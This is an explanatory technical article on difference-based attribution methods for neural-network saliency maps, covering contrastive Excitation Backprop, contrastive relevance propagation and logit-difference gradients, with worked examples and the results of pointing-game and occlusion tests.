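# Difference-based attribution methods for neural network saliency maps

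## What a saliency map shows and why background appears in it

Difference-based attribution methods are used to find which parts of an input a neural network's output depends on. Most work on them concerns networks that classify images. An ordinary attribution method takes one network, one image and one class, and scores each pixel by how much it mattered to that class. Arranged in the shape of the image, the scores form a saliency map (or attribution map), which people usually view as a heatmap. Saliency maps often highlight background, such as grass, sky or furniture, along with the object that the class names. A difference-based method tries to correct this well-known fault by subtraction. It compares the original network with a changed copy, or one class's score with another's, and keeps the difference. There are several such methods, none of them standard, and they differ mainly in what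 they subtract.

### From image to class score

A convolutional network, the usual image classifier in this literature, passes an image through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer slides small filters of learned weights over the layer beneath it. One filter produces one channel, and the channel's grid of activations is a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Between layers sit ReLU units, which compute $\max(0,z)$: a positive value goes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. The last layer adds up weighted features into one raw score per class, the logit $S_c$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

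$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Most saliency maps nevertheless explain a single logit, which causes much of the background that appears in them.

### Five basic maps

**The plain gradient.** Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image $x_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function, whose weights are the gradient:

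$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

A pixel scores high if a tiny change to it would change the class score a lot. For colour images, "Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" uses the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels. It differentiates the logit instead of the probability. The paper explains this choice for a companion experiment, which generated an image to maximise a class score, by noting that a probability can rise merely because rival scores fall. The logit depends only on evidence for the chosen class, but that includes any evidence the class shares with its rivals.

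**Gradient times input.** This map multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value:

$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient times input estimates how much the score would drop if a pixel were set to zero (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016, *Not Just A Black Box*). *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates how this differs from the gradient alone with a model that predicts capital from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient ranks the second investment far ahead. If the first investment is 1,000 and the second is 10, gradient times input gives 1,050 and 100, which puts the first ahead. The rankings differ because the gradient measures sensitivity around the present input, while gradient times input measures each investment's contribution relative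 to zero.

**CAM.** Class activation mapping, from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, works on the last layer of feature maps instead of on pixels. It needs a network that pools each feature map $f_k$ into a single number and feeds those numbers straight to the output layer. If $w_k^c$ is the weight from channel $k$ to class $c$, the map is

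$$M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_k^c\, f_k(u,v)$$

The map gives each location the evidence for the class that its own features supply. In a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round top and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part. If the network pools by summing and has no bias term in its last layer, swapping the order of two sums shows that the map's values add up exactly to the logit, $S_c = \sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v)$. The map is coarse, with around 14 by 14 cells stretched over the image, and most networks lost one or two percentage points of accuracy when Zhou and colleagues rebuilt them to fit the method.

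**Grad-CAM.** Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to rebuild. They replaced the output weight with the average gradient of the class score over a feature map $A^k$ with $Z$ cells:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Channels that raise the class score get more weight, and the map shows where those channels are active. On the kind of network CAM requires, $\alpha_k^c$ equals $w_k^c$ up to a constant, so Grad-CAM is CAM with negative values set to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues added this step because negative values probably belong to other classes in the image, and they report that maps without it sometimes highlight more than the chosen class.

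**Layer-wise relevance propagation.** Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output score as a fixed amount of "relevance" and hand it back layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and feeds unit $j$ through the weight $w_{ij}$, then

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj}}\,R_j$$

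Each unit passes its relevance down to its inputs in proportion to how much each contributed, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. This requires dividing by the sum of the contributions, which fails when the sum is zero, so a common version adds a small constant to the denominator. Ancona and colleagues proved that this version gives the same map as gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs.

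The positive-weights rule behaves differently. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, derived it for layers whose inputs are all zero or positive, as they are after a ReLU. It keeps only the positive part $w_{ij}^{+}$ of each weight:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj}^{+}}\,R_j$$

Only inputs that helped to activate a unit receive a share of its relevance, so total relevance stays constant and no share is negative. This assumes that the image contains no evidence against the class, which Ancona and colleagues found to be false on their tasks. Without negative shares, evidence against the class cannot offset the relevance of a background texture that mildly supports it, and a texture that supports many classes can collect positive relevance for each of them.

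### Why background lights up

The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* includes a photograph of a greyhound beside a book. A standard network labelled the photograph "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The gradient map marked the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM marked only the book. Both maps may be wrong, or the network may have used something near the book. The chapter points out that there is no ground truth to compare the maps with. Researchers have offered several explanations for why saliency maps mark the background, and more than one can be true at once.

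One explanation, from Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, is that a ReLU blocks only negative values. Any background pattern that activates a filter therefore passes through, later layers connect to it, and the gradient flows back along the same route to the background pixels. They found many such activations in every convolutional layer of a small network for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. To test whether the activations mattered, they outlined the objects in 100 correctly classified images and gradually blanked out the background activations in random order, tracking the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest of the other nine. On average, the gap was still positive after all the background activations had been blanked out, and most images kept their class.

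They also trained a new network after pasting the same 10-by-10 patch of random pixels into the corner of every training image. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 74.6% without the patch to 73.1% with it. Because the patch was identical in every image, it could not help distinguish the classes, yet the gradient on it was not zero.

Kim and colleagues concluded that background gradient carries no useful information, but the experiments support a narrower claim. A positive gap means that the network could do without the background, though the background may still have added to the logit. The patch never varied during training, so nothing pushed the network's sensitivity to it down to zero. The network's output therefore still depends on the patch, even though the patch is irrelevant to the task, and a gradient map that marks it may be showing that sensitivity correctly.

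Their remedy, Rectified Gradient, changes the backward pass. In ordinary backpropagation the gradient $R_i$ arriving at a ReLU unit continues downward if the unit's activation $a_i$ is above zero. Rectified Gradient lets it continue only if

$$a_i R_i > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a high percentile of these products within the layer, the 98th in their visual comparisons. Filtering at each layer does more than trimming the finished map, because small irrelevant gradients grow as they multiply on their way down. Kim and colleagues tested the method by replacing the pixels that each map ranked highest, retraining the network and measuring the accuracy left, where a lower figure means a better map. Rectified Gradient scored 0.5385 and gradient times input 0.5408. The plain gradient scored 0.5568, no better than removing pixels at random (0.5562). When they replaced the lowest-ranked pixels instead,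 with lower again better, the advantage was much larger: 0.3382, against 0.4455 for the plain gradient and 0.3928 for the best competitor. So the method was good at telling which pixels a classifier can spare, and only slightly better than simpler maps at finding the ones it needs. It contains no subtraction. A threshold discards whatever is weak, whereas a difference discards whatever is common to both sides.

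Another possible cause is sharp local variation in the gradient. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its gradient jumps from one piece to the next, so two images that look identical to a person can have quite different gradient maps. SmoothGrad, a common treatment, averages the maps of about 50 copies of the image, each with random noise added. Researchers disagree about whether the jumps mean anything. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained networks that differed only in how sharply the ReLU bends, with ten random starts per dataset. Networks with a sharper bend had gradient maps with more fine grain. They argue that this grain reflects the network's real use of fine detail, and that a method that smooths it away explains a smoother network than the one being studied. Kim and colleagues disagreed, and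 thought they had refuted the idea that the noise truthfully reflects the network. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes the question as still uncertain.

Mehrpanah and colleagues studied pixel-scale grain, while Kim and colleagues studied whole regions outside the object, so the two groups were partly measuring different things. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image, as SmoothGrad does, should reduce grain, but it cannot remove a patch of lawn where the gradient points the same way in every copy. Kim and colleagues did find background in SmoothGrad maps.

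Saturation hides real evidence rather than creating background activity. Shrikumar and colleagues give a toy network with two inputs and one ReLU. The output is 0.5 when both inputs are at the reference value of 0, and 0.1 when both are at −1, where the ReLU is off. Moving the inputs from 0 to −1 therefore lowers the output by 0.4, but both gradients at −1 are zero because a small change to either input leaves the ReLU off. Their method, DeepLIFT, compares each activation with its value on the reference input, and assigns one third of the −0.4 to one input and two thirds to the other. Saturation can still make existing background more conspicuous, because software normally stretches a map to fill the colour scale, and weak background looks strong when the object is dim.

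The explanation that leads most directly to subtraction concerns features that many classes share. Suppose a feature with activation $a$ feeds every logit through the same weight $w$, so that $S_c = wa + r_c$, with $r_c$ standing for everything else. Then

$$P_c = \frac{e^{wa + r_c}}{\sum_k e^{wa + r_k}} = \frac{e^{r_c}}{\sum_k e^{r_k}}$$

Shrikumar and colleagues showed that a feature that adds equally to every class's logit has no effect on any probability, but a map of the logit $S_c$ still includes its full contribution. For example, suppose CAM is applied to a network with two classes, cat and dog. A grass channel has activation 3 on the lawn and weight 2 for both classes. A whisker channel has activation 2 on the face, with weight 4 for cat and 1 for dog. The cat map is 6 on the lawn and 8 on the face, so the lawn looks almost as important as the whiskers. The dog map is 6 on the lawn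 and 2 on the face. Subtracting the dog map from the cat map leaves 0 on the lawn and 6 on the face.

Shrikumar and colleagues proposed a fix of this kind in 2016. From each weight into a class they subtract the average weight of the same feature over all $n$ classes:

$$\bar w_c = w_c - \frac{1}{n}\sum_k w_k$$

The softmax probabilities do not change, but a feature that contributes equally to all classes now scores zero. In effect, the map explains how far a class's score exceeds the average across classes. The calculation ignores where a feature is in the image, so fur on the cat's back cancels along with the lawn if it supports "dog" just as well.

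It is harder to say how much real background activity comes from shared features. Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph of a cat and a dog in which pixel-level maps for the two classes look nearly identical, as they would if the classes shared features. But those maps came from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that drops negative signals during the backward pass. Kim and colleagues cite a proof by Nie, Zhang and Patel that this variant partly reconstructs the image regardless of the network's output. The similarity may therefore come more from Guided Backpropagation than from features the two classes share.

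### Two ways to take a difference

Write $A(f,x)$ for the map that an attribution method $A$ produces for the output $f$ on the image $x$. Let $f'$ be the output to subtract. It may be the logit of another class, the same logit in a modified variant of the network, or a dual unit, an imaginary output that stands for "not this class". A difference method can then compute

$$A(f,x) - A(f',x) \qquad\text{or}\qquad A(f - f',\,x)$$

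The expression on the left computes two maps and subtracts one from the other. The expression on the right first takes the difference between the two scores as a new output, then computes a single map of that output.

Both give the same result when $A$ is linear in the network's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists linearity among the standard axioms for attribution methods. The signed gradient is linear because the derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives. Gradient times input is also linear, as is CAM when applied to two classes of one network.

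Linearity fails when a method takes absolute values or sets negative values to zero. Suppose the weighted sum inside Grad-CAM at some location is −1 for $f$ and −3 for $f'$. Both maps show 0 there, and so does their difference. Grad-CAM applied to $f - f'$ shows 2, because the location favours $f$ over $f'$ even though it counts against both. The positive-weights rule has the same problem, because taking the positive part of a difference generally gives a different result from subtracting the positive parts. Two papers that apply the same basic method to the same pair of outputs can therefore publish different maps if one subtracts the outputs and the other subtracts the maps.

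Display software stretches each map to run from 0 to 1. Doing this before subtracting the maps stops equal amounts of background from canceling. A difference map is also negative wherever the image supports $f'$ more than $f$. Clipping, which replaces those negative values with zero, makes the picture cleaner but discards the evidence that favors $f'$.

The choice of $f'$ matters more than any of this. In some methods, such as DeepLIFT, the reference is an input, and Sarpong and Commey give an example of this kind that can be checked by hand. The example uses $f = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1) and Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one. Starting from (0, 0), each feature gets half the credit. Starting from (1, 0), the second feature gets all of it. Both answers are correct because each explains a different change.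 A difference map likewise explains a contrast with a reference, so the choice of reference determines which contrast it explains.

### How researchers test the maps

The pointing game is a common test of saliency maps. The tester chooses an object class, finds the highest point of the map for that class, and counts a hit if the point falls on an object of that class. The score is the share of hits, so it measures how well the maps agree with human labels. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a map that correctly peaks on the water would count as a miss.

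The insertion test adds pixels to an empty or blurred image in order of saliency and tracks the class score. The deletion test removes pixels from the original image in the same order. If the map is good, the score rises early under insertion and falls early under deletion. However, half-erased images look unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is damaged rather than because evidence for the class is gone. For this reason, Kim and colleagues retrained their networks after removing pixels.

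The randomisation test, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces learned weights with random ones and recomputes the map. If the map barely changes, it cannot have depended much on what the network learned. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, since a map that changes could still be wrong about which pixels mattered.

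## Subtracting the map of a network with changed output weights

The classes of a deep classifier share every layer except the last, so a zebra score and an elephant score are sums of the same features with different weights. Suppose the saliency map for zebra marks the grass. One remedy is to copy the network, change the weights into the copy's zebra output so that it represents "not a zebra", map that output for the same photograph, and subtract this map from the original. The copy computes the same feature maps, so it also responds to the grass. Anything left after the subtraction must come from the output weights, the only part that changed.

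This comparison is unusually well controlled. It doesn't need a second photograph or training run, either of which would introduce other differences, or a hand-drawn outline of the background. It doesn't need a rival class either, because "not a zebra" comes from the zebra weights. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) turned the idea into a method called contrastive Excitation Backprop, and most later methods of this kind build on it.

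### Winning probabilities and the dual unit

Excitation Backprop treats the backward pass as a random walk down the network. The walk starts at the output unit for the chosen class. From a unit $a_i$ it steps to a unit $a_j$ in the layer below with probability

$$P(a_j \mid a_i) = Z_i\,\hat a_j\,\max(0,\,w_{ji})$$

Here $\hat a_j$ is the activation of the lower unit, $w_{ji}$ is the weight from it to $a_i$, and $Z_i$ is the factor that makes the probabilities of moving from $a_i$ sum to one. The walk is most likely to reach units that are strongly active and have large positive weights, and it never follows a negative weight. The rule assumes that activations are never negative, which ReLUs guarantee, and that a high activation means the unit has detected its pattern.

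Adding up all the routes into a unit gives the probability that the walk passes through it:

$$P(a_j) = \sum_i P(a_j \mid a_i)\,P(a_i)$$

Zhang and colleagues call this the unit's winning probability, after a model of human visual attention in which neurons compete and the winner takes all. To make a map, they stop the walk at an intermediate layer and sum the winning probabilities of all channels at each location. The arithmetic is the same as in the positive-weights rule for relevance propagation, except that the total propagated is 1 instead of the logit.

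The subtraction is easiest to follow with matrices. Let $P_0$ be a row vector with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others, and let $P_1, P_2, \dots$ hold the step probabilities for each layer in turn. The map is then

$$C = P_0\,P_1\,P_2 \cdots P_{n-1}$$

The dual unit's incoming weights are those of the class with their signs reversed. Reversing them changes the first step of the walk, from $P_1$ to $\bar P_1$, and leaves every other step alone. So the two maps share all their factors but one, and

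$$C - \bar C = P_0\,(P_1 - \bar P_1)\,P_2 \cdots P_{n-1}$$

A single backward pass is therefore enough. Zhang and colleagues compute the first backward step twice, once with each set of weights, subtract the results, and propagate the signed difference back through the rest of the network. They then clip the final map at zero.

The cancelling happens in the lower layers, where features that count for zebra and features that count against it depend on the same patch of the image. Nothing cancels in the layer just below the output, because each feature there has either a positive or a negative weight for zebra and so appears in $P_1$ or $\bar P_1$ but never in both. The dual map shows only the evidence against zebra, not everything else in the picture.

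For example, suppose the zebra score is $h_1 - h_2$. On one photograph, unit $h_1$ gets 6 from stripes and 4 from grass, and unit $h_2$ gets 5 from an elephant's trunk and 5 from grass. The walk from the zebra unit must go to $h_1$, because only $h_1$ has a positive weight, and there it splits 6 to 4 between stripes and grass. The walk from the dual unit must go to $h_2$, where it splits evenly between the trunk and grass.

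| | Stripes | Trunk | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra map | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Dual map | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Difference | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| After clipping | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Grass made up 40% of the original zebra map, but only the stripes remain. The clipping also hid the trunk, which was strong evidence against zebra but looks the same as the grass in the finished map.

The zebra score in the example is $10 - 10 = 0$, so on balance the network has no evidence for a zebra, yet the map has a clear peak on the stripes. The walk starts from a total of 1 whatever the score is, so both maps add up to 1 and their difference adds up to 0. Unless the maps are identical, the difference must be positive somewhere. This may explain why Selvaraju and colleagues found that on COCO, which contains photographs of cluttered everyday scenes, the contrastive map marked arbitrary regions when the network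 predicted a class that was not in the picture. Grad-CAM's map looked more reasonable in those cases.

### Pointing at objects and drawing boxes around them

The pointing game comes from the same paper. Zhang and colleagues ran it on COCO and on VOC07, another collection of labelled photographs. They reported separate scores for difficult images, in which the named object covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one object of another class is present. They also tested, on ImageNet, how well the map could be used to draw a box around the main object. The figures below are for GoogleNet, one of the three networks they used.

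| Test | With subtraction | Without subtraction | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing accuracy, difficult VOC07 images (higher is better) | 72.3% | 60.4% | 61.4% |
| Pointing accuracy, difficult COCO images (higher is better) | 48.3% | 37.1% | 36.3% |
| Box error, ImageNet (lower is better) | 57.0% | 38.7% | 41.6% |

Excitation Backprop pointed about as accurately as the plain gradient without subtraction, and adding subtraction raised its accuracy by 11 or 12 percentage points. The contrastive map had the best score in 69 of COCO's 80 classes and did especially well on small objects such as ties and remote controls. It still failed where two objects usually appear together. For example, given the class "sink", it pointed at the tap. A tap is evidence for a sink, so there is no reason for the subtraction to remove it.

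In the box test, by contrast, subtraction raised the error by more than 18 points. Zhang and colleagues kept the pixels above a threshold, drew the tightest rectangle around them, and counted an error if its overlap with the true box was less than half of the area the two boxes covered together. They attribute the increase to the contrastive map usually marking only the most distinctive part of an object. Consistent with this explanation, when they chose a threshold for each method on separate images, the best value for the contrastive map was zero, the lowest available, which keeps every positive pixel.

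A third experiment, on matching phrases in captions to regions of photographs, shows that subtraction helps to pick out a small object among others but hurts when the task is to cover a large one. With five guesses per phrase, subtraction raised the share of correctly located clothing from 37.7% to 47.6% but lowered the share of correctly located people from 68.6% to 63.5%.

*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) repeated the 2016 pointing game experiments with new code. Subtraction still helped. On the difficult VOC07 images, with the deeper network ResNet50, it raised the score from 70.8% to 82.1%, while the gradient scored 56.8%. But the new comparison added Grad-CAM, which scored 82.3% without subtracting anything. On VGG16, an older network, Grad-CAM scored 74.0% and the contrastive map 66.5%. The 2016 results are therefore good evidence that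 subtraction improves Excitation Backprop, but weaker evidence that a method needs subtraction to do well at the pointing game.

### Which maps the dual unit can help

The dual unit does nothing for some of the commonest maps. Its score is the class score with the sign reversed, apart from any bias term. The gradient of $-S_c$ is minus the gradient of $S_c$, so subtracting the dual's signed gradient map from the original gives

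$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \left(-\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right) = 2\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

The dual of a signed gradient map is its negative, so subtracting it gives the original map at twice the strength. Many gradient maps show only the size of the gradient, so the map and its dual are identical and the subtraction leaves zero everywhere. CAM behaves like the signed gradient. Its dual map is $-M_c$, so the difference is $2M_c$, and the highest point stays where it was. Zhang and colleagues measured 61.9% for CAM on the difficult VOC07 images both before and after subtraction. Subtraction doesn't improve Grad-CAM either, because it brings back the negative values that Grad-CAM had set to zero, and clipping the result removes them again.

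Deconv works much like the gradient, but sets negative signals to zero at each ReLU on the way down. When the output weights change sign, a different set of signals gets through, so the second map is no longer a mirror image of the first. Zhang and colleagues scaled each Deconv map to add up to one, then subtracted one from the other. Pointing accuracy rose from 49.4% to 67.7%, a bigger gain than for their own method.

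Deconv and Excitation Backprop both discard negative evidence during the backward pass. The dual unit collects this evidence in a second map, and subtracting that map restores it. The zebra example fits this reading. Gradient times input, which keeps the signs throughout, gives 6 for the stripes, −5 for the trunk and −1 for the grass, exactly ten times the values in the unclipped contrastive map. (The match is exact because $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal. When they differ, dividing each map by its own total changes how much cancels.) The dual unit therefore partly corrects a fault in the rules it is used with. It may do more, since both contrastive maps did better at pointing than the gradient, which keeps all signs in the backward pass and scored 61.4%.

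*Understanding CNNs from excitations* (2022) found the same asymmetry in a different way, by adding a map of positive excitation to a map of negative excitation. The sum was not blank, as it would have been if one map were the reverse of the other.

The gain also depends on keeping the two maps on the same scale at every layer. When Zhang and colleagues sent the contrastive signal down without the factor $Z_i$, which makes the probabilities out of each unit add up to one, accuracy on the difficult VOC07 images fell from 72.3% to 41.6%, slightly below the 42.6% from always pointing at the centre of the picture. When they instead computed the two maps separately, scaled each one as a whole and subtracted at the end, accuracy was 58.1%. Both variants did worse than not subtracting at all.

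### Contrastive relevance propagation

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, applied the idea to layer-wise relevance propagation. They first tested the plain version. For each test image, they made a relevance map for each of the network's top three classes, and a fourth for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred. The four maps were almost identical. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the zebra map and the elephant map both showed both animals.

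A ReLU unit that is off has an activation of zero, so it receives no relevance, whichever class is chosen. A max-pooling layer passes on only the largest value in each small patch, and on the way back only the unit that supplied this value receives relevance. In the forward pass, before a class is chosen, the image determines which ReLUs are on (the ReLU masks) and which units supply the largest values (the pooling switches). Gu and colleagues concluded that the masks and switches fix the pattern of the map, and that the choice of class changes the values only slightly.

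The argument has a gap, because masks and switches determine which units can receive relevance but not how much each one gets. A map can therefore change a great deal without any new pixel receiving relevance. The plain gradient also passes through the same masks. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) rejected the explanation in *When Explanations Lie*. They attributed the similarity between maps to the positive-weights rule, which multiplies by non-negative numbers at every layer and gradually removes the differences between classes. In both accounts, the maps for different classes have a large part in common, which the subtraction is meant to remove.

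Gu and colleagues built the dual in two ways. Their first version, CLRP1, takes the score of the target class and shares it out equally among all the other classes. CLRP2 reverses the signs of the target's output weights, as Zhang and colleagues had done. In both versions the final map is

$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

The map and its dual start from the same score, and relevance propagation preserves that total, so their sums are equal and subtracting one from the other requires no rescaling. Gu and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a single noisy pixel can distort a scaling based on the largest value. A class with a score of zero, like the zebra in the worked example, has no relevance to propagate, so its map is empty.

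On photographs with zebras and elephants, both versions marked only the animal that the class named. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that maps for similar classes still looked alike. They also tested the maps on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images by covering the 9-by-9 pixel patch around each map's highest point with average values from the dataset and measuring how far the activation of the correct class fell. A larger drop means that the patch contributed more to that activation.

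| Map | Fall on AlexNet | Fall on VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random point | 0.0766 | 0.0809 |
| Gradient | 0.1716 | 0.3760 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.1843 | 0.4480 |
| Plain relevance | 0.1624 | 0.3713 |
| CLRP1 | 0.2093 | 0.3844 |
| CLRP2 | 0.2030 | 0.3913 |

Subtraction helped on both networks. On AlexNet, it moved relevance propagation from last place among the real methods to first. On VGG16, the improvement was small, and Guided Backpropagation ranked first by a wide margin, even though it partly reconstructs the image regardless of the network's output. It probably did well because most ImageNet photographs show one main object. A map that highlights the most conspicuous object will usually find the correct class, so the test does little to measure whether a method can tell classes apart.

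CLRP2 also works on units inside the network, since any unit has incoming weights to reverse. Gu and colleagues took a photograph that VGG16 had classified as a toyshop and mapped eight active units from a fully connected layer. The plain relevance maps were nearly the same for all eight, but the contrastive maps highlighted different toys, including a lion for one unit, a gorilla for another and a panda for a third. Covering the patch marked on a unit's map usually lowered that unit's activation more than the others'.

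### Weighting the rival classes

CLRP1 treats all rivals alike. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, rewrote it as a choice of what relevance each output starts with. If the target class $t$ has logit $z_t$ and there are $N$ classes, then

$$R_n = \begin{cases} z_t & n = t \\[2pt] -\dfrac{z_t}{N-1} & n \ne t \end{cases}$$

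With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, an elephant standing beside the zebra and a teapot that isn't in the picture each get a penalty of one 999th of the zebra's score. Iwana and colleagues also drew a toy network in which equal penalties make the map mark the wrong input. One hidden unit strongly supports the target, but it also links to two other classes, and their combined penalties cancel all of the unit's relevance.

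Their remedy is to start from the gradient of the softmax probability. If $\hat y_n$ is the probability of class $n$, the target starts with

$$R_t = \hat y_t\,(1-\hat y_t)$$

and each rival $n$ starts with $R_n = -\hat y_n\,\hat y_t$.

The starting values still add up to zero, but each rival class now gets a negative value proportional to its probability. Suppose the network gives zebra 0.6, elephant 0.3 and all other classes together 0.1. Zebra starts with $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, elephant with $-0.18$, and the remaining 998 classes share $-0.06$. Elephant gets three quarters of the negative total, compared with about a thousandth under CLRP1. This version has no dual unit, and the "not a zebra" side of the comparison is a mixture of the other classes, weighted by the probabilities the network gave them.

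Iwana and colleagues tested the method on VGG16 by covering a patch of up to 9 by 9 pixels around each map's highest point. For the correct class, covering the highest point of the softmax-gradient map lowered the class's probability more than CLRP or plain relevance propagation did at every patch size. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, lowered it slightly more still with the larger patches. They then repeated the test for the class that the network ranked second, which is a better test of whether a map can tell classes apart because that class often belongs to another object in the picture. Here the softmax-gradient map had the largest effect at every size, and Guided Grad-CAM had less effect than CLRP. With plain relevance propagation, covering the highest point raised the probability of the second class, presumably because the point lay on the main object.

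In the example pictures, the map for "spider web" leaves out almost all of the spider, and the map for "submarine" leaves out the people and buildings. The method did badly when the target filled the whole image or was a minor part of the scene, such as chocolate sauce on a dish. Iwana and colleagues attributed these failures to rival classes overwhelming the target, and saw the same problem with CLRP. *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023) criticises both methods more sharply, arguing that pixels that support other classes may also support the target, so removing them can delete important parts of the object, or all of it. The poor boxes of 2016 point to the same weakness.

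### Later uses

Results on video show most clearly what remains after the subtraction. *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2017) adapted contrastive Excitation Backprop to recurrent networks, which read a video frame by frame and carry information forward. The networks named the action in a clip, and the score measured how often the highest point of the map fell on the person performing it. Subtraction lowered the score from 61.5% to 39.1%. For a network that treated every frame as a separate image, it fell from 55.8% to 37.0%. The contrastive maps marked the waves for surfing and the hoop for a basketball dunk, rather than the people. People appear in many kinds of action, so a standing figure does little to tell the classes apart. The subtraction removed this shared evidence, as intended, and left the distinctive scenery.

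The same maps were better than ordinary ones at finding when an action took place. Bargal and colleagues spliced clips of different actions together and looked for the stretch of video with the highest total saliency. When they knew in advance that the action lasted 65 frames, the contrastive maps scored 73.5% and the ordinary ones 56.3%. When they did not know the length, they started at the frame with the highest total and widened the window until the total turned negative. This required the negative values that Zhang and colleagues had clipped. On unedited videos, the contrastive map found a moment within the action 65.1% of the time. Taking the moment when the class probability peaked did about as well, at 65.8%, and combining the two methods reached 77.4%.

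Zou, Kolouri and colleagues (2019), in *Neuromodulated Goal-Driven Perception in Uncertain Domains*, used the method to direct a network's attention. Each input showed two noisy handwritten digits side by side, and the network was given a goal, such as finding the odd digit. A contrastive map for the goal highlighted the pixels of one digit, and the highlighted image then went through the network again. The network identified the correct digit in 87% to 95% of 10,000 test pairs, depending on the goal.

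Subtraction does not always clear the background. Nam, Choi and Lee (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Relative Sectional Propagation*, found positive and negative relevance left in backgrounds and watermarks after contrastive Excitation Backprop. They traced similar leftovers to channels with opposite signs at the same location. In a photograph of a person and a dog, the map for "person" may be negative over the dog when summed over all channels, while some single channels there are still positive. During the backward pass, the positive and negative values cancel, the difference between person and dog shrinks, and irrelevant places such as the corners of the image begin to stand out. Nam and colleagues therefore set a unit to zero whenever its sign differs from that of the total at its location, before continuing the backward pass. One version of their method starts from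 contrastive Excitation Backprop and adds this step.

*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) still lists CLRP and the softmax-gradient version among the relevance-propagation methods. Work on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, keeps the contrast but mostly uses differences between class scores instead of the dual unit. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023) starts relevance propagation in text classifiers from the score of one class minus the score of a chosen alternative, and *CREG* (2026) builds a contrast from logits for models that handle both images and text. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) is closer to the method of Iwana and colleagues. It applies a contrast weighted by softmax probabilities to a vision transformer, using maps that combine attention weights with gradients. The contrast gave a more detailed map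 for each class on a photograph where "pad thai" and "rice" had similar probabilities. It made little difference on a photograph with a single dominant class and many rivals at around 5%, as one might expect when many weak rivals share the penalty.

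## Differentiating the difference between class scores

A dual unit adds nothing to a plain gradient map, because it takes its weights from the same class that the map explains. A rival class has weights of its own. To find out why a network prefers "zebra" to "horse", one can subtract the horse logit from the zebra logit and take the gradient of the result, with no special rules for the backward pass. The last layer computes each logit as $S_c = w_c\cdot h + b_c$, where $h$ holds the activations beneath it, so

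$$S_c - S_k = (w_c - w_k)\cdot h + (b_c - b_k)$$

The difference is therefore the output of a copy of the network whose final unit has the weights $w_c - w_k$. A feature that supports zebra and horse equally has zero weight in this copy, so no gradient flows back through it.

### Why only differences between logits count

Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels the denominator and leaves

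$$\log\frac{P_c}{P_k} = S_c - S_k$$

So the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the two classes. A single logit fixes no probability at all.

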